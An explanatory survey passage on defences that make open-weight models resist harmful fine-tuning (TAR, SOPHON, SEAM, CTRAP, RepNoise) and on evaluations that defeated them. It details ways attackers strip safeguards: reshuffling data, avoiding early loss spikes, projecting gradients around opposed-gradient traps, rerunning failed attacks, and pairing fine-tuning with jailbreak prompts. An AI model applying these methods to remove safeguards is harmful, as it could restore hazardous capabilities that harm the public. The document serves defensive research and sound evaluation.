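For a large model, calculating exactly how the result of a long attack depends on the starting weights takes a lot of compute, so defenders often use a shortcut. They find the direction that would raise the loss at the attacked weights and apply it to the original weights, as if the attack had only shifted the weights by a fixed amount. In the two-weight model, the shortcut's update to $b$ has the right direction and about 70% of the correct size.

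### The first test

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-Tiny, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the restricted task was to infer their gender. They chose gender inference partly to represent how governments might use language models to identify minorities. They had to replace the gendered pronouns first. Otherwise, even a network with random weights could learn to infer gender from ten examples with over 90% accuracy, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for the method to remove.

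Henderson and colleagues trained the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack as effective as possible. In yes-or-no tasks, a model can have a very high loss because it gets every answer backwards, but an attacker would only need to flip the answers. They corrected for this before measuring the loss.

The real attacks searched over 50 training configurations, with runs of up to 1,000 steps. The attacker could even choose among configurations using the data that determined the final score. At every amount of training data tested, the defended model learned to infer gender about as well as a network that started from random weights. The defense needed only 16 simulated steps to achieve this. With no simulated steps, the method reduces to an older one that suppresses the restricted task at release, which had no visible effect on the model after fine-tuning.

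The defended model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than an ordinary BERT-Tiny, though the defence had included training on that task. Despite the paper's title, the model doesn't break down under attack. The experiment is a small proof of concept that used one pair of tasks and a tiny model, and the defender knew the restricted task in advance. It measured only how much data an attacker needs, so it doesn't show how much compute a determined attacker with plenty of data would need.

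### SOPHON and the image models

Research on image models had a similar starting point. Non-transferable learning trains a classifier to do badly on a restricted kind of image while still working on its original kind, for example by pushing its internal representations of the two kinds apart. It does not simulate fine-tuning. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a classifier that had learned ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The restricted task was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. At release, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10%, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised it to 84.4%, almost the same as the 84.8% of an unprotected model.

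Later defences included a simulated attack in the training objective. IMMA (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) did this for text-to-image models, to make them hard to adapt to harmful or unauthorised content such as imitations of an artist's style. SOPHON did it for classifiers and image generators. It alternates between simulated fine-tuning runs of 50 updates, with varied learning rates and batch sizes, and ordinary training on the original images. The defender counts the error after every simulated update, so a model that resists only at first still scores badly.

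Deng and colleagues had to replace the usual loss to make this work. The usual loss is $-\log \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the score for that class has size $1-\hat{y}$, so the push to make the model worse strengthens as the model gets worse. In some runs, the loss grew too large for the computer to represent. They therefore minimised $-\log(1-\hat{y})$, whose gradient has size $\hat{y}$ and shrinks as the correct class becomes less probable. They also used a loss that trains the classifier to give every class the same probability, and saw no instability in over 200 runs with these two losses.

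The SOPHON paper tested its defence on seven restricted datasets, five for classification and two of faces for image generation. After 20 passes through the attacker's data, the classifiers scored between 8.8% and 19.6%, not much better than guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch reached 62.7% in the same number of passes. The results held across five classifier designs, the least resistant of which reached 18.0%. The sixth design, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, had an error on faces of 0.705 after 20 passes, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. The defence lowered the main classifier's accuracy on its original images from 99.6% to 96.2%.

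Deng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a protected model takes about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. In their longer tests, two of the attacks took about ten times as long as training from scratch but produced a better classifier. After 30 more passes with optimisers that adjust their own step sizes, these attacks reached 75.6% and 78.8% accuracy, which is 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, though still below the result for an unprotected model.

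Deng and colleagues had also used Adam, one of the two successful optimisers, in their simulated attacks, so the defence did not fail just because the optimiser was unfamiliar. The simulated attacks may have been too short, since they lasted 50 updates and the longest tests lasted more than 10,000.

### Why images were easier

Pretraining adds only about 22 points to what a network can learn from CIFAR-10 alone. A defence for this classifier has to cancel only that modest gain, and the attacker could realistically train from scratch instead. A large language model gains far more from pretraining, and a defence would have to cancel nearly all of that gain.

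The permitted work was also much narrower than a chat model's. SOPHON's classifier had to keep recognising ten classes of photographs, and Deng and colleagues measured its usefulness by its accuracy on them. A chat model has to remain useful for an open-ended range of tasks, some of them close to the restricted subject. For example, a developer who wants to block questions about dangerous pathogens presumably still wants the model to teach cell biology.

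Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have more room to satisfy both goals. Of the five classifiers, the smallest (9.6 million parameters) kept 91.2% accuracy on its original images, and the largest (53.9 million) kept 96.2%. But when Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about 150 times the size of the largest classifier, they could not get a usable model. Its accuracy on general knowledge was 27.2%, where guessing gives 25%.

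They had more success with an adaptation of the method from *Self-Destructing Models*, but the model's general accuracy still fell from 67.3% to 49.1%, and attacks restored much of its biosecurity knowledge. Researchers may not get the best results from a method that competes with their own, so this is weak evidence of what either defence could achieve if others implemented it. It does show that the method for image classifiers does not work on language models without substantial changes.

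### TAR and language models

TAR's most important change is to what the outer loop measures. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it very high for the first few simulated steps and low afterwards, so an attacker would only have had to keep training. They replaced the loss with entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the same probability. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so at maximum entropy an attacker's examples would have a loss of $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$. The defender tries to keep the loss high throughout the attack.

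In the first stage of TAR, the defender trains the model to turn restricted text into fixed random patterns in its internal layers, which superficially removes its knowledge of the subject. In the second, the defender runs 750 rounds of the outer loop, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps. An extra loss term during these rounds keeps the model's internal representations of permitted text close to what they were before.

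Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge without asking for it directly. They ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity defence and 24 on each of the other two. The attacks used different data, optimisers and learning rates, and most ran for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy after these attacks, where guessing would give 25%. It includes LLMU, an earlier unlearning method that was the best of the four alternatives in their main comparison.

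| Subject | Undefended | LLMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

This was a large improvement over other methods, and most of it came from the simulated attacks. With only the first stage, biosecurity accuracy after attack was 61.6%, compared with 35.2% for the full method. The full method also reduced general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. Giving resistance less weight cut the loss on the biosecurity model from 12.6 points to 4.8, but raised its biosecurity accuracy after attack to 39.9%. A developer who cares a great deal about general ability might prefer that version.

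The averages are less informative about the fastest attack, which determines recovery time. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against methods that train only a small number of added weights and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

They also found an attack that combined permitted and restricted data in sequence and defeated an earlier version of TAR. After they added a short version of this attack to the simulations, accuracy under attacks of that type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But patching only helps with attacks that someone discovers before release.

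After an outside team reported that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data, Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software bug that had caused their original tests to reuse data orderings from training. After they fixed it, resistance was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks but unreliable at 1,000. They also found a good deal of restricted material in their permitted data and retrained the models without it.

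TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After attack, prompts designed to get around safeguards succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, they succeeded more often against the defended model (31.4%) than the original (14.7%), and the defended model's conversation score was lower, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1. A weak result here is consistent with the pessimistic argument, because a model that merely refuses still has the capability. But this version of TAR also used a different loss and only 100 rounds of the outer loop, so the comparison with the knowledge results is confounded.

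The most encouraging result for defenders is that longer simulated attacks make a model more resistant. When Tamirisa and colleagues increased the length from 8 to 64 steps, the attacker's loss stayed higher, and for longer. A developer can therefore increase resistance by using more compute. PATCHER, a defence from 2026, does this by scaling up the simulated attacks. It isn't clear that the added resistance justifies the compute. TAR used 750 rounds of 64 steps, or at least 48,000 simulated steps, to reliably resist attacks of 500 steps. However, the developer only has to build the defence once, while every attacker has to overcome it separately.

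Honest users can still adapt the defended model. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity accuracy hardly changed. But when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model's general accuracy was usually low as well. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they hold the attacker responsible for preserving general ability. They warn that the same loss of accuracy could also ruin a model for an honest user whose data happened to contain restricted material.

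### Models built to collapse

Other researchers have designed defences to cause this damage deliberately. An attacker can still train a self-destructing model, in this narrower sense, but the training also ruins the general abilities that make the model useful. The defence is meant to ensure that any attack strong enough to remove the safeguards also leaves the model useless.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences fail against strong attacks because the gradient on harmful data still points toward lower harmful loss. Their method, SEAM, tries to turn that gradient against the attacker. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_p$ the gradient on permitted ones. SEAM minimises

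$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\cos(g_h, g_p)$$

The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Minimising it makes a step toward harmful behaviour also reduce permitted ability. The unlearning term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The refusal term trains the model to decline harmful requests, which was also necessary to keep the model useful. To avoid computing second derivatives for billions of weights, Wang and colleagues estimate how the gradients change by comparing them at slightly different weights.

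SEAM had almost no effect on Llama2-7b before any attack. The model averaged 50.8% on four general tests with the defence and 51.6% without it, and it learned harmless tasks about as well with the defence as without it. The next table shows the results when Wang and colleagues built the defence from seven categories of harmful content and attacked the model with different categories. They strengthened the attack by raising its learning rate, and a classifier scored how harmful the answers were.

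| Attack strength | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, undefended | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

The strong attacks ruined the model, as intended. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks left the general scores largely unchanged, so this term seems to cause the collapse. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general score is above 30%. The weakest attack narrowly succeeded by that standard, though SEAM still cut harmfulness by more than half. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SEAM remains effective on unfamiliar categories.

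Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, set a trap of a different kind. They define a collapse loss that is low when the model predicts one fixed token $e$, whatever the context:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(e \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from ordinary conversation and $y$ its answer. Minimising this loss directly would produce a model that repeats the same word forever. CTRAP applies it only to the weights that would result from one step of harmful training:

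$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{alignment}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)\big)$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and helpful. The second is a meta-learned defence that simulates only one step of an attack. It trains the model to collapse when attacked, rather than to have a high restricted loss. Yi and colleagues favour collapse because a model that keeps its general abilities can use them to relearn whatever a more selective defence removed. In their example of a successful defence, the attacked model begins a normal answer and then repeats the word "error".

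In tests that fine-tuned Gemma2-9B on 100 to 500 harmful examples, a classifier flagged an average of 5.2% of the defended model's responses as harmful, compared with 39.4% for the undefended model and 32.0% for the best alternative defence. On three harmless tasks, the defended model learned about as well as the undefended one, or slightly better. The protection weakened with more harmful examples. The defended model's share of harmful responses rose from 2.5% after 300 examples to 11.3% after 500, compared with 65.5% for the undefended model after 500.

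These results are for a fine-tuning service. Someone with the weights can also choose the training settings, and CTRAP may be sensitive to them. In one test, halving the simulated step size raised the share of harmful responses from 2.2% to 8.4%, and multiplying it by five raised the share to 10.8%. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size simulates a real attack poorly. If so, an attacker whose steps differ from the simulated ones might also avoid much of the trap.

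### What opposed gradients can guarantee

The reasoning behind SEAM holds exactly for very small training steps, and so does its main limitation. Let $c$ be the cosine between $g_h$ and $g_p$. If an attacker takes a small step of learning rate $\eta$ down the harmful gradient, the permitted loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_p \approx -\eta\, g_p \cdot g_h = -\eta\, c\, \|g_p\|\,\|g_h\|$$

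When $c$ is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so the model gets worse at permitted work. But the attacker does not have to follow the harmful gradient. Subtracting the part of it that affects the permitted loss leaves the direction

$$d = g_h - \frac{g_h \cdot g_p}{\|g_p\|^2}\, g_p$$

For this direction,

$$g_p \cdot d = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_h \cdot d = (1 - c^2)\,\|g_h\|^2$$

A small step against $d$ therefore leaves the permitted loss unchanged and lowers the harmful loss by $1-c^2$ times as much as the original step. Unless $c = -1$, this factor is positive, and the attacker can make both losses fall by adding a little of $g_p$ to $d$.

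With $c = -0.5$, the attacker keeps 75% of the progress per step. This falls to 19% with $c = -0.9$ and about 2% with $c = -0.99$. In the last case, the attack would take roughly 50 times as many steps at the same learning rate. But the direction $d$ is shorter than $g_h$, so the attacker can raise the learning rate to compensate. If both steps have the same length, the attacker keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the progress, which is 14% even at $c = -0.99$. Opposed gradients can therefore slow an attack considerably, but only when the opposition is almost perfect.

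Perfect opposition is hard to reconcile with a useful model. If $c$ were −1 throughout a region of weights, every small change there that made the model better at permitted tasks would make it worse at harmful ones, and vice versa. But both kinds of task depend on grammar, reasoning and general knowledge, so improving any of these should tend to lower both losses.

This analysis is of little use for large steps, where curvature also matters. SEAM's general score hardly fell under the weaker attacks in the table but collapsed under the stronger ones, which suggests much of its effect comes from large steps. Some defences change the curvature directly to limit how large a step the attacker can take.

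A direction that lowers both losses may also be hard to exploit in a short attack. Mixing harmless examples into the attack data is a crude way to look for such a direction, and SEAM withstood it. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the SEAM model reached 9.5% harmfulness and kept its general score at 50.8%, while the undefended model reached 76.6% harmfulness. Wang and colleagues also report that SEAM held up when the attacker added a loss term to preserve performance on permitted tasks. They leave to future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving general ability.

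A more practical weakness of collapse is that it ruins only the copy being trained, so an attacker who holds the weights can start again from the original file. The attacker doesn't need to restore the collapsed model, which Wang and colleagues found extremely hard. If a thousand steps cost $10, as in the earlier example, a hundred ruined runs of 250 steps each cost $250. Working out what to change between runs also takes time and skill, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money. An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service is worse off, because the provider keeps the file, can charge for every failed run and can notice that the same customer keeps ruining models.

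## Whether the added cost survives a change of attack

The TAR and SEAM papers report large increases in the effort an attack requires or the damage it does to the model's abilities. Critics mostly accept these measurements but doubt that the increases hold for attacks other than those tested. If they don't, someone who has the weights can avoid them by training the model in another way.

The definition of recovery time shows why experiments struggle to settle this. A claim of resistance is about the fastest attack in a family $\mathfrak{A}$, but researchers can only run a sample $S$ of that family. The fastest attack in the sample may be slower than the fastest in the family, so

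$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) \le \min_{\mathcal{A} \in S} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A})$$

Every measured recovery time is an upper bound on the model's resistance. Even if a hundred attacks fail after 1,000 steps, they don't establish a lower bound of 1,000, because the next attack might succeed in 50 and show that the resistance is at most 50 steps.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

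An attacker chooses the data, optimiser, learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of training steps and which weights to change. Five options for each of these seven would give 78,125 recipes. The paper that introduced TAR reports testing 26 against its biosecurity model. Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing takes too much compute, and that nobody yet knows which recipes a good test needs and which are redundant.

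A recipe can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence, such as a badly chosen learning rate. In the two-weight example, the learning rate alone made the difference between 230 steps and 4. An attacker whose run fails will adjust the settings and try again, but researchers who hope to show that their defence works have less reason to do so, even if they are honest.

In research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), small changes in the attack have repeatedly defeated defences published at leading conferences. For an attacker who is fine-tuning a model, one of the simplest changes is to continue the same training for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that this mostly erodes the resistance of current defences.

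### Repeating the inventors' own attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model to turn harmful text into random noise in its internal layers. The tests used models released by the defences' developers, and most of the attacks were ones the developers claimed their defences could withstand.

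The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's data in the same order, so each attack had only one possible outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

They then repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, again five times each. The defended model started at about 25% on the biosecurity questions, the score expected from guessing. The TAR paper had reported that two of the attacks had no effect and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60%, close to the score of the undefended model. The originally reported scores lay within the range of the five runs, so the inventors had not misreported anything, but had seen one outcome of a process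 that varied a lot.

These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so the results refute the claim of resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the version that Qi and colleagues examined. Tamirisa and colleagues now make a narrower claim about 500 steps, which the results don't refute.

The definition of recovery time averages over this kind of luck, but an attacker can rerun a failed attack and keep the best result. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is

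$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a defence stops 70% of fine-tuning runs, each run succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, and an attacker who makes five independent runs has an 83% chance of at least one success. The defence raises the expected number of runs needed for a success from 1 to only about 3.3.

Luck can also change which defence looks better. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise had a lower harmfulness score than a rival defence with one seed (15.7 against 27.5), but a higher one when the researchers averaged over three seeds (32.3 against 25.6).

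### What the TAR experiments had measured

Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, very large gradients made the loss jump during the first few steps. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model too badly for training to recover. When they designed an attack that avoided this early damage, the loss fell smoothly and the model regained most of its accuracy.

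If this explanation is right, part of TAR's apparent resistance came from a hazard at the start of training, which an attacker has to get past only once, rather than from the amount of training needed to recover the restricted knowledge. The explanation would also account for why the choice of training software mattered. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used public program instead of the inventors' own code, the attacks on both defences became more consistent and generally more successful.

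The TAR paper's headline figure was an average that obscured the most effective attacks. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, it covered 28 attacks, but 20 of these applied the same approach to the same dataset with different settings. TAR's inventors had found that training a small number of added weights largely broke it, but only two of the 28 attacks used this method. Suppose that 26 attacks reach 30% accuracy and two reach 60%. The average is 32%, which looks close to guessing even though an attacker could use either of the two that work.

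A low score did not always mean the model lacked the knowledge. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and had people and GPT-4o read the full answers, the score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. The second released model did not have this weakness, but it became too sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

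Training on harmless data also suggested that abilities had survived. Qi and colleagues restored much of a RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions by training it on 100 harmless examples. The examples came from earlier attacks that had selected or designed them to weaken safeguards, so typical harmless data may have less effect. Qi and colleagues also restored much of TAR's biosecurity accuracy by training on the permitted biology data, but this result is harder to interpret because Tamirisa and colleagues later found restricted material in that data.

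### A wider search for attacks

The durability study covered two defences and chose attacks partly based on how those defences worked. *TamperBench* was broader and more automated. Hossain and colleagues used the publicly released defended models and also rebuilt seven defences on three models of about eight billion parameters each, with the settings from the original papers.

TAR performed best, but only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it lowered the average StrongREJECT score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79. It had no effect on the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, but the average score under malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more.

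TAR's gain of 0.06 is no larger than the difference that routine training can make in models without any special defence. Across the malicious attacks, the ordinary post-trained version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, while the version with only pretraining averaged 0.84. In the Llama family, the post-trained models scored higher, seemingly because they gave better answers once they complied.

Simple attacks were enough. Combining harmful fine-tuning with prompts designed to get around refusals worked best on 14 of the 21 models in the main comparison, with a mean score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning of all the weights was just behind at 0.82. None of the nine attacks targeted a weakness in a particular defence, so an attacker who adapted to the defence could presumably do at least as well.

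*TamperBench* is less informative about how much training an attack takes, because it records how harmful a model becomes under the best attack configuration found, but not how many steps that took. A defence that made every attack ten times as long could get the same score as no defence, if the longer attacks still fitted within the search.

### How many steps remain

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared ten earlier methods by how many steps an attacker had to train before the model answered more than 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. They ran nearly all the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried up to five learning rates, with three random seeds each. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, one of the defences that failed.

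All ten methods failed at some learning rate. The table shows five of them at the lowest and highest rates. ELM, RMU and NPO are unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a model through training.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at the slowest setting | Steps at the fastest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached by 510 | 23 |
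| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached by 510 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | Not reached by 510 | 40 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached by 510 | 66 |

The slowest setting is an example of how an under-tuned attack can mislead even a careful researcher. The undefended model reaches the target in 93 steps, while TAR goes only from 29% to 31% after 510. Someone who tested both models would have what looks like a proper control but would still miss an attack that succeeds in 66 steps. Success on the undefended model doesn't mean an attack is well tuned for the defended one, because the defence may change which settings work.

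The number of steps TAR took fell sharply as the attack improved, but at each of the four faster settings it was still between 3.3 and 6.6 times the number for the undefended model. The comparison therefore doesn't support the view that resistance is only an artifact of the choice of attack. TAR started with a lower score, which gave the attacker further to go, but that is unlikely to explain most of the delay, since ELM started even lower and reached the target in 20 steps.

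The exact ratios are uncertain. The researchers seem to have checked the scores every ten steps, so the undefended model may have reached the target before step 10. All the runs used the same test. Among the ten methods, only filtering dangerous material from the pretraining data took longer than TAR, at 126 steps, and that model had a different base. Rosati and colleagues report that curvature-aware optimisers also undid earlier defences very easily.

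Results for images varied in a similar way. Rosati and colleagues attacked an image generator from which nudity had been erased. The defence IMMA substantially reduced the attack's effect. After the attack, a detector counted 311 instances of nudity in a set of 205 images without IMMA and 128 with it. But IMMA failed within ten passes through the data when the training aimed to restore the erased style of Van Gogh.

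### What a severalfold delay costs an attacker

Defenders can reasonably reply that a severalfold increase in cost still hinders attackers. Qi and colleagues concede that a defence may raise the average attacker's costs even if it does nothing against the best attack. They compare an honest claim about a defence to the TL-15 rating of a burglary-resistant safe, which means only that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

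Whether the delay matters depends on what a step costs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. Suppose the model has 8 billion weights and each step processes 100,000 tokens. One step then takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{5} = 4.8 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second finishes this in 12 seconds. If it rents for $3 an hour, the step costs one cent, in line with the earlier assumption of $10 per thousand steps.

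| Case | Steps | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, fastest attack | 10 | 2 minutes | $0.10 |
| TAR, fastest attack | 66 | 13 minutes | $0.66 |
| TAR, if the early claim had held | 5,000 | 17 hours | $50 |

On these assumptions, TAR adds 56 cents to the attacker's bill. A defence that withstood 5,000 steps would raise the bill to only $50. To raise it to $10,000, a defence would have to withstand a million steps, 100,000 times the undefended model's ten. Larger models cost more to attack, but attacking a model with 400 billion weights would still cost only $33 if the same 66 steps sufficed.

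The delay is also tiny compared with training from scratch. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens, the attack on the undefended model uses one ten-millionth as many, and the attack on TAR uses about seven ten-millionths. TAR therefore closes almost none of the gap between the training needed to redirect a capability and the training needed to build it.

These figures leave out the work of finding an attack that succeeds, and a defence may add more to that work than to the successful run itself. Suppose that almost any recipe works on the undefended model, but an attacker has to try 40 recipes for 500 steps each to break the defended one. The search takes 20,000 steps and costs $200, or 2,000 times the cost of the undefended attack. The attacker also has to be able to tell a badly tuned run from a hopeless one. A defence could therefore stop an unskilled attacker who gives up after the first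 failure, even though a specialist could easily afford the search.

This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because one skilled person can do the search and publish the recipe or the altered model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. An unskilled attacker who can download a suitable model doesn't have to defeat the defence. The comparison with safes also fails here, because opening one safe does not open every copy of it, and a burglar usually has to finish before someone arrives.

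The reply is stronger when safeguards are lost by accident, since an honest developer isn't searching for the fastest attack. CRL helped in that case. Booster and a version of TAR also did better against the weakened attack once Hossain and colleagues had tuned them for it. Tuning TAR improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning Booster improved the Llama-3-8B base model's score from 0.56 to 0.41, a smaller gain than on Qwen3-8B. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the defence's damage to general ability.

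A company that sells fine-tuning may be able to limit attackers to weak attacks like this, because it controls the data and the length of training. The developer of an open-weight model can state which family of attacks it assumes, but can't stop attackers from using others.

### What a fair test would report

A fair test would begin with a claim that specifies the restricted task, the kinds of training, the attacker's budget and the attacker's skill. Qi and colleagues urge developers to state whether they claim protection against harmless changes, a limited set of attacks or any adversary. A defence that prevents only accidents is useful, but its developer shouldn't call it tamper-proof.

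The researchers would then search separately for the best attack on the defended model and on the undefended one. They should give both searches the same budget and report how many recipes they tried. It would also help to plot the fastest recovery found so far against the size of the search. If the last few recipes still made recovery faster, the search stopped too early. Some attacks should come from people who have studied the defence, since the weakness of TAR became clear only when Qi and colleagues looked at how its training runs failed.

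Evaluations should give the fastest successful attack more prominence than the average. They should also repeat the attack to measure how often it succeeds, because an attack that works once in three attempts takes about three runs. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and capability together as the attack continues, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. The resulting curves show whether the defence has prevented recovery or only postponed it, and whether the attacker ends up with a useful model. Testing several answer formats would guard against mistaking a failure to choose a multiple-choice letter for a lack of knowledge.

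The number of fine-tuning steps alone is a poor measure of what an attack requires, since one step can process a few hundred tokens or a million. Casper and colleagues list tokens, compute and effort as alternatives. Readers could judge which attackers a defence could deter if a report gave all of these, along with the amount of restricted data and the hours of skilled work. Developers rarely publish this much detail. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release.

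## Whether slow fine-tuning can be guaranteed mathematically

Experiments can only give upper bounds on a model's resistance, because someone may still find a faster attack. A proof, called a certificate, could in principle give a lower bound by showing that no attack in a stated family can recover the restricted task in fewer than a given number of steps. Most attempts to find a certificate start from curvature, because curvature limits how large a training step can be.

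### Curvature and the condition number

The single-weight loss $\frac{1}{2}hx^2$ has curvature $h$ and its minimum at $x = 0$. Its gradient is $hx$, so a step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta h$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is above $2/h$, every step lands farther from the minimum than the last. High curvature therefore forces the attacker to use a low learning rate, but this alone does not slow fine-tuning, because a single step at $\eta = 1/h$ reaches the minimum however large $h$ is.

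The difficulty comes from having many weights, because the loss can be steep in one direction and almost flat in another. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. For a bowl-shaped loss, the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, are the curvatures in the steepest and flattest directions. Their ratio is the condition number, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, so progress along the flattest direction may be very slow.

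A standard theorem covers losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. If $\theta^*$ is the best set of weights and the learning rate is $1/\sigma_{\max}$, then after $t$ steps

$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

The squared distance is guaranteed to fall by a factor of 100 within about 44 steps when $\kappa = 10$, and within about 46,000 steps when $\kappa = 10{,}000$.

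The theorem gives an upper bound on the remaining distance, so if a defender raises $\kappa$ to 10,000, the attacker needs at most 46,000 steps. This does not certify that fine-tuning will be slow, which would require a proof that the attacker needs at least that many steps.

The loss $\frac{1}{2}(10{,}000x^2 + y^2)$, which has a condition number of 10,000, shows how large the gap can be. An attacker who starts at $(0, 1)$ needs about 23,000 steps to reduce the squared distance a hundredfold, but one who starts at $(1, 0)$ reaches the minimum in a single step. From $(1, 1)$, one step only halves the squared distance, but it cuts the loss from 5,000.5 to 0.5. Recovery time depends on the loss, so an attacker can recover a task long before the weights are near their best values.

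### Making only the harmful task badly conditioned

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use $\kappa$ to define what it means to immunize a model. Their theory covers linear probing, in which the attacker keeps the released model's features fixed and trains only a linear layer on top of them. The feature extractor is a matrix $\theta$, and the loss is the squared error. The Hessians for the harmful and permitted tasks are then

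$$H_H = \theta^\top K_H\, \theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_P = \theta^\top K_P\, \theta$$

where $K_H$ and $K_P$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of inputs, which record how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. An immunized model must have a much higher $\kappa$ on the harmful task than the raw inputs would give. On the permitted task, $\kappa$ must be no higher than with the raw inputs, and performance must remain about the same.

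Suppose the inputs have two features. The permitted inputs have a variance of 100 in the first feature and 1 in the second, and the harmful inputs have the reverse. Both tasks start with $\kappa = 100$. If the extractor shrinks the first feature tenfold, the permitted task's curvature becomes 1 in both directions, so its $\kappa$ falls to 1, which helps honest users. The harmful task's curvatures become 0.01 and 100, so its $\kappa$ rises to 10,000, which hinders the attacker.

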